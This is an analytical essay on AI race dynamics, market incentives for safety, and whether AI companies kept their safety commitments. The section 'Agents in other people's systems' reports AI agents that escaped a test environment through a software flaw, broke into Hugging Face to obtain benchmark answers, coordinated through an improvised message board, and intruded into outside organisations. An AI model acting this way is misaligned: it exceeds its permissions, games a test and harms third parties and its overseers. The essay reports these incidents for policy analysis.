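| The AI Futures Project's scenario | Three companies; a takeoff of 18 months at full speed; a 75% chance of catastrophe at that speed, or 40% under a strict safety regime |
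| Gan's own assumptions | Racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research and 5% on safety; computing power doubles every six months; the prize is half of what the labs stand to gain; the discount rate is 0.25% a month |
| Fitted to match the rest | How quickly safety research reduces the danger; how much arriving early improves a lab's odds of winning |

The fitting matters most for the strength of competition, which Gan adjusted until racing labs chose the 50 per cent he had assumed. The model therefore cannot be evidence that competition makes real companies hurry. It shows how strong competition would have to be for companies to go that fast knowing they were running a 75 per cent risk. If companies instead believe the risk is small, much less competition could explain the same speed.

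With a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe at full speed, the gap between racing and the common rule shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21, and competition accounts for less than half of that gap on average. If the chance of catastrophe is below about 12 per cent, or the takeoff is shorter than about 13 months, no amount of competition makes labs choose the assumed speed. The finding that racing labs go faster than they would under a common rule is more robust than any of the specific numbers, and the 69 months in particular is not a forecast.

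### Racing towards something you expect to regret

In both models so far, each company still hopes to gain from winning. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, found that companies may race even without that hope. In their model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety as they compete to be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. As the number of firms rises, the industry puts more of its resources into speed. Above a critical number, the firms keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them.

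A hypothetical example shows how racing can be rational for a company that fears a catastrophe. Suppose the first firm to build AGI has a 40 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, in which every firm loses 100, and otherwise gains 60. Its expected payoff is 0.6 × 60 − 0.4 × 100 = −4, so every firm would prefer that nobody built AGI, which has a payoff of 0. But if a rival builds it first, the firm faces the same risk with no chance of the gain, and its expected payoff is −40. A firm that believes someone will build AGI regardless would therefore much rather be first.

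Explaining the result to UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school, Dziuda said firms race because "other firms are racing." A catastrophe would hurt them whether or not they took part. This would explain why some executives warn of disaster while spending billions to develop the same technology quickly. It requires them to believe that their own withdrawal would change little, which is also a convenient belief for anyone who wants to stay in the race.

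The Chicago model and Gan's differ over what one cautious company can do. According to UChicago Harris, if one firm makes a promise to go slower that its competitors can rely on, they should slow down too, and all of them may end up better off. In Gan's model, rivals slow down if the prize is large compared with what each lab would keep anyway, and may speed up a little if it is small. The two models partly agree, since even in Gan's baseline a large cut by one lab makes the others ease off. They differ on how much the others ease off, and settling that would require observing what rivals do after a real company slows down.

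### When danger stops the race

A race that continues despite fear of a catastrophe might still stop if the danger were greater. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines when profit-seeking firms would slow down without a government making them. In its model, two firms can watch each other and change speed at any moment. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate *g*, slower than the firms' top speed of 1. There is no risk as long as the more advanced firm stays at or below the level that safety knowledge can handle. Beyond that level, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible, and the risk can grow as the firm gets further ahead of safety knowledge. "Pacing" means advancing no faster than safety knowledge does.

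In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm's own progress raises its profits at rate *α*, and its rival's progress lowers them at the smaller rate *β*. Racing instead of pacing adds 1 − *g* to a firm's speed. If both firms race, each firm's profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*). A firm that speeds up while its rival's speed stays the same gains more, (1 − *g*)*α*. Fudenberg and Koh compare these two gains with the "effective hazard", a single number that measures the danger of racing.

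If the hazard is below the smaller gain, racing is worthwhile even when both firms do it, and pacing cannot last. If the hazard is above the larger gain, a leading firm would slow down for a while even if its rival never did, so all-out racing is not an equilibrium. If the hazard is between the two gains, racing and pacing are both equilibria.

In one example, the cut-offs are 0.5 and 1, and the hazard is 0.9. Two firms that start level and pace each other earn 0.40 each, in units of their initial profits, while two that race earn about 0.345 each, so both would rather pace. But if one firm starts slightly ahead and its rival is determined to race, the leader earns 0.340 by pacing until the rival catches up and then racing again, slightly less than the 0.345 it would earn by racing from the start. Each firm therefore does better to slow down if it expects the other to slow down, and to race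 otherwise.

In this middle range, it is hard to predict conduct from incentives alone. Entirely selfish firms with fixed payoffs may either race or hold back, depending on what they expect of each other. Promises, reputations and public statements of a mission can therefore affect the outcome even if nobody involved has an unselfish motive. Restraint by a company in this position would not show that it cared about the public.

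High risk does not stop every race. When firms have already gone far beyond what safety knowledge can handle, waiting for it to catch up means a long period of lost growth and continuing danger, so the leader may prefer to keep going indefinitely. In this model, firms that start near the safe level can stay there, but those that start far above it may never return to it. Faster progress in safety makes pacing easier to sustain. Patience also helps, because the worst dangers of a race come late.

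Fudenberg and Koh also reach nearly the opposite conclusion from Armstrong and colleagues about information. If firms can hide new capabilities until release, a firm can break an agreement to pace and build a lasting lead before its rival notices. In the middle range, pacing may then last only if rivals discover a breach soon enough. Letting outside evaluators track a company's unreleased models would speed up that discovery.

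The two results are compatible. When each team makes one irreversible choice, information is dangerous because teams can use it to decide how much safety to give up. It is useful when rivals have time to respond, because they can catch cheating. Frontier companies probably have time to respond now, but they might not in the last few months of a race if progress is much faster by then.

### People playing the race for money

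These theories all describe what selfish players would do. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in such a race. They recruited paid participants online, paired them and told them that each represented a company competing for technological supremacy. The main analysis covers 338 people.

In every round, both players chose between safe and unsafe development without seeing the other's choice. Safe development moved a player forward one step, and unsafe development one and a half. Unsafe development also earned more points in the round, 2.4 instead of 1 against a safe rival and 2 instead of 0.6 against an unsafe one. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round. The player further ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players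 split them.

Only winners, including those who tied, risked a setback that would wipe out everything they had earned in the game. The risk rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development. For a winner who had chosen it in every round, the risk was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

The researchers had registered two predictions in advance, and both failed. People played no more safely at a maximum risk of 90 per cent than at 60, and their general appetite for risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, did not predict their choices. (They added the 10 per cent group later. It did play less safely than the other two.)

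| Maximum risk of a setback | 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe choices by participants | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| Unsafe choices predicted by theory | 99% | 98% | 2% |

The second row comes from *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), which reconstructed a model in which players copy whichever strategies earn more. The model predicts almost universal recklessness until the risk becomes very high, and then almost universal caution. The participants showed a mix of recklessness and caution at every level of risk. Fernández Domingos and Han could bring their model closer to the data by allowing for many more errors and much weaker pressure to copy success, but the model then relies less on people pursuing their interests skilfully.

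The rival's previous choice predicted players' choices better. In a simple version of the analysis, the odds that a player chose unsafe development were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had chosen it in the previous round. The evidence for the effect named in the paper's title, falling behind, is much weaker. After a round in which both players had been safe, each extra step of lead was associated with about a quarter lower odds of an unsafe choice, but this result was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant when players' opening moves were left out. When players had just made an unsafe choice themselves, the pattern disappeared or reversed. Across all rounds, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to play unsafely. The effect is hard to isolate partly because unsafe play puts people ahead, so the leaders include many who played unsafely from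 the beginning.

Both findings about rivals came from exploratory analysis, after the planned tests had failed. The experiment also had no group that played without a rival, so it cannot show how much of the unsafe play was due to competition.

### Language models playing the same game

Pham and colleagues had seven language models play the game. In the first five rounds, the share of unsafe choices ranged from 17 per cent for GPT-5-nano to 83 per cent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, compared with 56 per cent for people. Claude Sonnet 5 chose unsafe development 22 per cent of the time and Claude Opus 5 33 per cent. GPT-5.4-nano was close to the human average at 54 per cent, but similar averages can come from different sequences of moves. The researchers sorted these sequences into eleven common patterns and found all eleven among the human players, while most of the models used only a few.

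The models may not have been playing the game as the researchers intended. In a separate check, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22 per cent of the time. The seven models in the main comparison may well have understood more, but this check did not cover them. The models' choices also depended on the character their instructions assigned them. Changing it from very cautious to very willing to take risks raised a model's share of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, whereas among people the measured taste for risk had made almost no difference.

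Anthropic's and Google's managers were not playing, so a low score for a Claude model or a high one for a Gemini model is no evidence of how careful either company is. The results would be more relevant if companies let AI agents make some of their competitive decisions, because the choice of model and the wording of its instructions could then matter as much as the incentives.

The human experiment is more informative, but it is still weak evidence of how often companies take risks. Its participants played for about 20 minutes for a bonus of at most £5, while a company has months to decide, lawyers and a board to consult, and far more to lose. But cautious and bold participants behaved alike, which is evidence against the idea that only unusually greedy or daring people take risks in a race. The experiment also suggests checking company records to see whether safety practices slip soon after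 a rival's do. Finding that pattern would be better evidence about companies than running the game with more participants.

### What if companies care, or safety costs less?

The theoretical models all give companies selfish payoffs, though any enmity between companies may have unselfish reasons. None of the models tests whether real companies are selfish. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms in their model counted any of the losses to society. In one of Gan's calculations, if each racing lab counted all the harm its own speed did to the industry, but none of the harm to the public, the share of its computing power spent on research would fall from 50 to 3.1 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 33 per cent.

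But a mission can also make a company race harder, if the company thinks the world is safer with it in the lead. Its concern for others then weakens one of Gan's two forces but may strengthen the other.

The models also assume that going faster makes the outcome less safe. Armstrong and colleagues subtract safety from a team's score, and the Chicago model divides limited resources between speed and safety. In Gan's model, speed leaves less time for safety research, while in Fudenberg and Koh's, firms can't affect how quickly safety advances. The researchers wrote the same trade-off into the rules of the experiment.

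A weaker trade-off between safety and speed would change the results a great deal. If each precaution in Armstrong and colleagues' race slowed a team only half as much, perhaps because some of the work also improved the product, the runner-up would have to give up twice as much safety to make up the same lead. The leader's limit would rise from Δ/*e* to 2Δ/*e*. In the example with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader could choose a safety level of 0.8 instead of 0.4, and the chance of disaster would fall from 60 to 20 per cent, even though the teams were as selfish and hostile as before. How much a real precaution slows a developer depends on the engineering and on what customers will pay for, and neither the models nor the games measure it.

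## When does self-interest favour safety?

Some precautions earn a company more than they cost. Few people would buy a car without working brakes, as OpenAI pointed out in *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019). Similarly, a business that puts an AI model in front of its own customers will pay more for one that doesn't invent refund policies or insult people. An AI company known for accidents may lose those buyers and struggle to hire researchers who could work anywhere. So even without lawsuits or fines, a purely selfish AI company has reasons to invest in safety. How much it invests depends on who benefits from a precaution and whether they can tell that the company took it.

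### Who pays for a safer model?

Most businesses that use AI rent a model from a provider and build a product on it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyses a supply chain with one provider and several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot to answer customers. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers but, Tsoy assumes, the provider's does not.

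The provider moves first, by deciding how much safety training to give the model. It then bargains with each firm over the fee. Each firm decides how much safety training to add for its own product, and finally the firms compete for customers. In a simple version of Tsoy's formulas, a firm's cost per sale is *a* + *b*/*N*, where *b* measures the accident costs that training can reduce and *N* is the useful safety training behind the product:

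*N* = *k* + √*n*.

Here *k* is the firm's own training and *n* is the provider's, which starts at 1 to account for the safety the model already has. The square root reflects that general training helps less with any one firm's task. Each firm has a target for *N*, beyond which more training would cost it more than it saved. If the provider supplies less than the target, the firm makes up the difference.

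In Tsoy's model, competition makes firms more careful than their joint profits would justify. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from its rivals, which benefits that firm but not the industry as a whole. With ten firms selling fairly similar products, Tsoy's formulas can give a safety target twice as high as the one that would maximise the industry's profit. This is the reverse of a race to the bottom, because safety training in the model lowers costs and doesn't delay any firm's launch. But as more firms enter, each sells less and sets a lower target.

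The provider's position is weaker. It gains from safety only because firms will pay more for a model that saves them money, and bargaining gives it only a share *φ* of that saving. Suppose that there are *m* firms, that training costs the provider and the firms the same per unit, and that the firms pay a flat subscription. As long as the firms are still topping up, the provider does best by choosing

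√*n* = *mφ*/2.

The provider and the firms together would do best if the provider supplied *m*/2 units of useful safety, where *m* is the number of firms. With ten firms, an equal split of the savings and a target of 8, the provider supplies only 2.5 units and each firm adds 5.5, at a total cost of 60.25. If the provider supplied 5 units, each firm would add only 3 and the total cost would fall to 54. The firms could all gain by paying the provider to supply more, but each negotiates its own fee after the provider has decided how much to supply. If the firms pay by use instead of by subscription, the provider invests even less.

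In that example, the final product is equally safe either way, and the provider's underinvestment only wastes money. The underinvestment makes products less safe when the firms invest nothing in safety themselves. A travel agency can train a chatbot not to give legal advice, but it can do little about how the provider contains its unreleased models.

Tsoy argues that having several providers would lower fees without changing how much anyone invests in safety, provided that switching is difficult. Ramp, a company that manages business spending, reports in its newsletter *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3* that switching is getting easier. Tsoy's model explains why a provider might spend too little on preventing toxic or mistaken answers, but it excludes the catastrophic risks that some founders fear.

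### The race to the top

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that a careful company can use market pressure to improve the whole industry. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls this the "Race to the Top". Rivals can adopt safety techniques the company publishes, and its risk reports help the public oversee the industry. Its responsible practices also attract talented people, which pushes other companies to match those practices.

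Amodei describes how competition for recruits can favour safety. Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, and many joined because of some responsible practice. When one of them accepts, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that the practice was the reason. Once a few have done so, he writes, other companies become much more interested in the practice "almost without fail". Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. Amodei grants that commercial competition also drives a race to the bottom. He also acknowledges that a leading company can do more to improve other companies' practices, but that staying ahead speeds up the field.

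The recruiting argument is plausible. Good researchers are scarce, they learn more about a company's conduct than its customers do, and some of them care about harm to strangers. A company could therefore attract them by taking precautions that no customer would pay for. But Amodei leads a company that competes for those researchers and is preparing to sell shares. He also doesn't say what X was, which rivals responded or when, and a rival can take an interest in a practice without adopting it.

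The spread of written safety frameworks is easier to check. Anthropic published a policy linking stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its own framework that December, Google DeepMind in May 2024 and Meta in February 2025. This order fits Amodei's account, but governments were also pressing for such frameworks. Britain asked companies to publish safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, companies including Meta promised to publish frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025. Recruiting may have helped, but government pressure explains the later adopters' timing at least as well.

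The same problem will arise with embedded evaluators, outside testers who get access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed to them on its own in autumn 2026 and has begun working with some. Since the White House accord recommends similar steps, a rival that also adopts them may be responding to the accord rather than to Anthropic.

### Agents in other people's systems

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. It had turned off some of the usual safeguards, and the test computers could reach outside only through a program for installing software packages. According to OpenAI (2026), the models found a previously unknown flaw in that program and used it to get onto the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data, might hold the answers to the test, and broke in to get them. Tom's Guide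 reported in *AI agents are going rogue* that about 700 agents took part in the test and coordinated through a message board they had improvised inside OpenAI's systems.

OpenAI detected the activity on 19 July (Avcioglu, 2026, *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents*), after Hugging Face had already stopped it. One of OpenAI's teams had seen models reach the open internet in late May, and the company later admitted that such signals could have prompted a faster response (Metz and Stone, *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*).

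Three other companies had incidents in tests involving Irregular, an independent testing firm. The details below come from Tom's Guide and from Reuters' *How Claude and Open AI models hacked companies* (2026).

| Company | When | How the models got online | Whose systems they entered |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July 2026 | Broke out of the test environment | Hugging Face; a customer of Modal Labs |
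| Anthropic | From April 2026 | Error in the test set-up | Three unnamed organisations |
| Google | May 2026 | Error in the test set-up | Three unnamed companies |
| Meta | Not disclosed | Error in the test set-up | One unnamed company |

The disclosures are an example of a practice spreading quickly. OpenAI made its disclosure on 21 July. Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and announced its findings on 30 July. Two of the three affected organisations hadn't noticed the intrusions until Anthropic told them, so Anthropic could perhaps have kept quiet. Meta confirmed its incident in early August, after *The Information* had reported it. Anthropic followed OpenAI's example within days, too soon for candidates' job choices to have had much to do with it.

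### Did customers leave?

Patrick Moorhead, a technology analyst, predicted in August that the incidents would cause the companies "direct customer business issues" (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit*). He also said that businesses were giving security more weight when choosing suppliers. Ramp's records, which cover more than 70,000 American companies, offer a way to check the prediction, though Inc. Russia notes that they overrepresent technology firms and omit many large corporations.

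| Share of Ramp's business customers paying each company | May | July | September | October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 41% | almost 44% | 43.8% | 44.8% |
| OpenAI | 39% | 40% | 40.6% | 40.6% |

These figures show no loss of customers. A month after OpenAI's disclosure, *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market* (Kitson, 2026) described the company as catching up. Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, credited the popularity among developers of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had broken into Hugging Face. He attributed Anthropic's slower growth to the high price of its Fable models and to data storage requirements. Some customers had objected when Anthropic decided to keep Fable users' data for 30 days, so buyers did react to a policy that affected them directly.

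Anthropic's revenue also grew, reaching $16.8 billion in the third quarter, 45 per cent more than in the second, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. The Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* put revenue for the first half of the year at $16.3 billion, less than in the third quarter alone. Mowshowitz considered the quarter disappointing by Anthropic's standards, but he blamed the data policy and the quality of its models relative to its rivals'. When the company filed to sell shares in late October, CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* still put its expected value at more than $1 trillion.

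A small effect could fail to show up in these numbers. A business that halves its spending still counts as a customer, and 1 per cent of firms account for 80 per cent of what Ramp's customers spend on OpenAI and Anthropic. Spending per employee at the heaviest-spending firms fell by 3 per cent between July and September, but Ramp mainly blames falling prices, since customers were using more AI over the same period. Unhappy customers also had few alternatives, because four of the largest providers had all had incidents. SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, did gain 2.2 percentage points in October, but *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) attributes its rise to its coding tools and a popular agent.

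The companies changed their practices anyway. OpenAI tightened its internal controls "at the cost of research velocity" and asked the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to assess what had happened. By early October it was searching about 50 petabytes of data and had alerted more than 100 organisations to unauthorised activity by its agents, according to Reuters' *OpenAI alerts more than 100 organisations over rogue AI agent activity* (2026). The Financial Express' *Rise of rogue AI* reported that Microsoft, Nvidia, IBM, Hugging Face and others had formed an alliance to build open-source security tools.

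Self-interest could explain these changes even though few customers left, because the next breach might hit a company's own customers. Political pressure could also explain them, since the White House had summoned executives from the main AI companies and a congressional panel had asked OpenAI for a briefing. The people in charge may also have acted simply because they were alarmed.

### Safety that buyers can't see

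Markets reward a precaution most when it protects the buyer and the buyer can see that it works. OpenAI said that the Hugging Face breach had not affected its own customers' data, products or services, so a business choosing a coding tool that August could treat the breach as a problem for others.

| | Easy for buyers to see | Hard for buyers to see |
|---|---|---|
| Protects buyers | Fewer wrong answers | Protection of stored data against theft |
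| Protects everyone else | Refusing to help with a cyberattack | Containing unreleased models; preventing rare disasters |

Companies gain little from preventing rare disasters, on both counts. As in the example of the three months of testing, the company bears only part of the loss, and the largest share it can bear shrinks as the disaster grows. A company worth $1 trillion can lose at most a tenth of what a $10 trillion disaster would cost. Buyers also can't learn much from the company's record. If a precaution cuts the yearly chance of a disaster from 0.2 to 0.1 per cent, a company that takes it has a 99 per cent chance of avoiding the disaster over ten years, compared with 98 per cent for a company that doesn't.

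Investors also overlook risks to other people. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else. IPO filings are meant to inform investors, so the omission is weak evidence of what Anthropic's leaders care about. But the filing suggests which risks are likely to affect the share price.

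Some disasters would still badly hurt the company responsible. If terrorists used a chatbot to make a biological weapon, its maker might not survive the scandal, so even a selfish company has a reason to block such requests. But part of the damage would fall on its rivals. Anthropic warned in its filing that a serious incident involving any frontier AI could harm the whole industry's reputation (Boston 25 News, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*). Sharing the damage weakens each company's own reason to be careful, much like the hazard externality in Gan's model, but it also gives companies a reason to police one another. The American nuclear industry set up and paid for its own inspectorate, but only after the accident at the Three Mile Island plant in 1979.

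Embedded evaluators could reveal some hidden precautions before an accident, but most customers would still have little reason to pay extra to protect strangers. Researchers choosing between job offers might care more, so hiring is the most likely way for a market to reward this kind of safety. The strength of that pressure depends on how many researchers would turn down better pay or more exciting work for a safer employer. Companies could help answer that by publishing the reasons candidates give for refusing their offers.

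## Have AI companies kept their safety promises when keeping them became costly?

Customers and recruits can't reward a precaution they never see, so AI companies have tried to make their care visible by promising it in public. Since 2023 they have made promises to governments and published safety frameworks of their own. A company that thinks only of itself will keep a promise when keeping it costs less than breaking it. Say that keeping a promise costs *C*, and that breaking it would cost the company *B* in lost staff, trust and political goodwill. The company keeps its word when *C* < *B*. If it also gives weight *w* to the harm *D* that the promise spares other people, it keeps its word when

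*C* < *B* + *wD*.

If *B* is $100 million and *D* is $1 billion, a purely selfish company will spend up to $100 million to keep the promise, and a company with a *w* of 0.25 will spend up to $350 million. A self-interested company would therefore keep cheap promises and drop or rewrite expensive ones, while a company led by its mission would also keep some of the expensive ones.

### The White House promises of 2023

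Between July 2023 and July 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary promises to the Biden White House. These included letting people attack their models to look for dangerous abilities, rewarding outsiders who report flaws, and protecting their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched each company's own publications up to the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored all 16 companies on every indicator, agreed on 76 per cent of the 480 scores, and settled the rest with their colleagues. The average company scored 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, with 13 per cent.

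Some of the results fit the prediction. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which is also a way of advertising them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government. Security for model weights averaged 17 per cent, and eleven companies scored nothing. (The results section gives an average of 22.9 per cent, but that is impossible if eleven companies scored zero and none of the others got full marks.)

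Other results don't fit this pattern. Rewards for reporting flaws are cheap, and a company that offers them has good reason to advertise them, yet companies averaged only 34 per cent on this promise. They averaged 92 per cent on marking AI-generated sound and images, partly because companies that made no models for generating them got the points automatically. The eight that did make such models still averaged 84 per cent.

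A zero in this study means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company kept a commitment. Companies had promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments, and describing how model weights are protected can help someone steal them. Some of the companies hardly develop models, so they had little to protect. A company with a high score might have done the same things without promising anything. The companies that signed first averaged 69 per cent and the second group averaged 45 per cent, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers' existing practices were closer to the promises.

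### From Seoul to the Safety Index

At the 2024 Seoul summit, AI companies promised to publish frameworks saying which risks they would consider intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below an intolerable level. The second promise is harder to keep than the first, because a company that stops work on a model could lose its lead.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), the most recent broad assessment, includes evidence on both halves of the Seoul promise, though it does not score the promise itself. Seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to early June. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published and updated frameworks. Z.ai, a Chinese signatory also known as Zhipu, had no published framework more than a year after the deadline, and the Future of Life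 Institute was still urging Mistral, a French signatory, to publish a full one. On the more demanding half of the promise, the reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or voided their pledges to pause unilaterally.

| | White House promises, end of 2024 | Overall grade, July 2026 | Safety framework | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | C+ | B- | D+ |
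| OpenAI | 83% | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google | 77% | C | C | D |
| Meta | 67% | D+ | C- | F |

The grades are matters of opinion. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) pointed out that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on catastrophic risk, and that several of its reviewers share that concern. Mistral objected that the method penalises companies that release their models' weights. The finding about pause pledges depends less on opinion, because anyone can compare the old and new texts.

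### What Anthropic promised before and after February 2026

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research centre on AI governance. Anthropic kept the pledge through several revisions, the last of which was its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), and dropped it when it rewrote the policy as the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

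| Situation | Policy of May 2025 | Policy of February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Security isn't ready for a more capable model | Pause training until it is | Must delay a highly capable model only if Anthropic is clearly ahead, or if all close rivals can show strong safety measures |
| A model in use lacks the required safeguards | Find an equally good stopgap; failing that, withdraw the model or delete its weights | Maintain or improve existing protections against chemical and biological weapons |
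| AI greatly speeds up AI research | At least enough security to stop states stealing the weights | Ambitious security research, detailed logs and alignment tests; security against states becomes a recommendation to the industry |
| Informing the public | Summaries of safety assessments at release | A Risk Report every three to six months, with outside review in some cases |

A footnote in Anthropic's older policy already said that if a rival passed a dangerous threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", because Anthropic's own contribution to the danger would then be small. If it did, the company would have to acknowledge how much risk AI systems posed, including its own, and press the American government to regulate. In 2026 Anthropic moved this reasoning from the footnote to the introduction. It set out recommendations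 for the whole industry and added, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons in a post announcing the change. The thresholds had proved much vaguer than expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. Governments had moved slowly. Some of the later safeguards might be impossible for one company to build, since RAND, a research organisation, had judged the strictest level of security for model weights "currently not possible". Anthropic said it could have made compliance easy by defining the higher levels loosely, but that this would have gone against the policy's purpose. It also argued that if one careful developer paused while the others went on, the developers with the weakest protections would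 set the pace of development.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thanked the company for admitting in advance that it would not keep its promises. He still counted them as broken, because people had relied on them, and thought the change would make later cooperation between companies and governments harder. In a second post, he wrote of the new text, "This is a plan of action, not a set of commitments." He expected it to have some influence on the company but to bind it very little. Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the rewrite and had not been at Anthropic when it made the original promises, thought it had been a mistake to make such specific commitments. Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that when the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin listed the rewrite among Anthropic's retreats in October, Dario Amodei defended it as necessary flexibility.

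On 10 November 2026 Anthropic told American regulators that it had met its threshold for AI-assisted research doubling the pace of AI progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that the company based this on the models it expected to build and did not think its newest released model had reached the threshold. Five days before Anthropic's statement, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had called it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed the threshold, while agreeing that the catastrophic risk from those models was low. Anthropic's 2025 policy had a similar threshold, worded differently, and reaching it would have required security against theft by states. So Anthropic rewrote one of its most expensive promises less than nine months before it might have had to keep it.

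That doesn't show bad faith, since Anthropic said openly that it was changing the policy before it reached the higher levels. It dropped the duty to pause but remained free to do so, as an update in April made explicit. In late November it paused general releases of new advanced models, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. But rivals and governments can't rely on the company to pause when it has no duty to.

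### OpenAI, Google and the weakest rival

OpenAI's first *Preparedness Framework*, in December 2023, barred the company from releasing a model whose risk remained above "medium" after safeguards. The April 2025 version let the company adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, it would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and stay more protective than the other developer.

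Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of May 2024 said the company would pause development or deployment, or take other steps, if a model neared a dangerous capability before the safeguards were ready. In February 2025 Google added that its adoption of the safeguards might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It reasoned that one company's precautions protect society only if the other developers take them too, and Anthropic gave a similar reason a year later.

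Stuart Russell, one of the index's reviewers, reads these changes as plans to release systems even when they are demonstrably unsafe. His reading goes further than OpenAI's clause, which on paper forbids any adjustment that would make severe harm meaningfully more likely. The weakness is that executives may have the final say on whether the conditions are met. The Future of Life Institute criticises OpenAI for letting its leaders override the internal safety group, and says it is unclear whether anyone at Google DeepMind can halt a release without the executives' agreement.

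Promises that depend on rivals can still be useful. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, selfish firms may all hold back if each expects the others to. Anthropic tries to create that expectation in its 2026 policy by promising to match the safety of its close rivals if every one of them can make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk. That condition becomes harder to meet as the number of rivals grows. If each rival had an 80 per cent chance of meeting it, independently of the rest, the chance that all of them would meet it is 51 per cent with three rivals and 11 per cent with ten. With ten, at least one company would usually fail and so release the others from their promises. The chance would be higher if companies followed one another's example, but they would need to see one another's safeguards to do so, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether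 the condition holds.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's name for advanced AI. The signatories were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. The heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting but did not sign, according to the Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. The one-page text asks each company to

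- monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep them from breaking into other systems;
- empower an internal team to check that these controls work;
- have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess them;
- give an independent committee of its board the job of overseeing them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, which might later become law. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the message to the companies as "police yourselves". Gan, whose model predicts that the accord won't slow the race, notes that it sets no penalties.

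All four duties cost a large company fairly little, and none obliges it to stop anything, so self-interested signatories would be expected to mostly comply. There is little evidence from the first two months. METR's November review of Anthropic is the kind of outside assessment that the accord calls for, but Anthropic had written outside reviews into its own policy seven months before signing, so the review would probably have happened anyway. To measure the accord's effect, someone would have to record what each company was doing in September and look for changes at those that had no outside evaluator or board committee at the time. This would be difficult because the duties, as reported, do not include publishing the auditors' findings.

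### Do the promises sort by cost?

The cost ratings below are rough judgements.

| Promise | Likely cost | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Report what models can do | Very low | All 16 companies did |
| Reward people who report flaws | Low | Half of the 16 showed no evidence of it |
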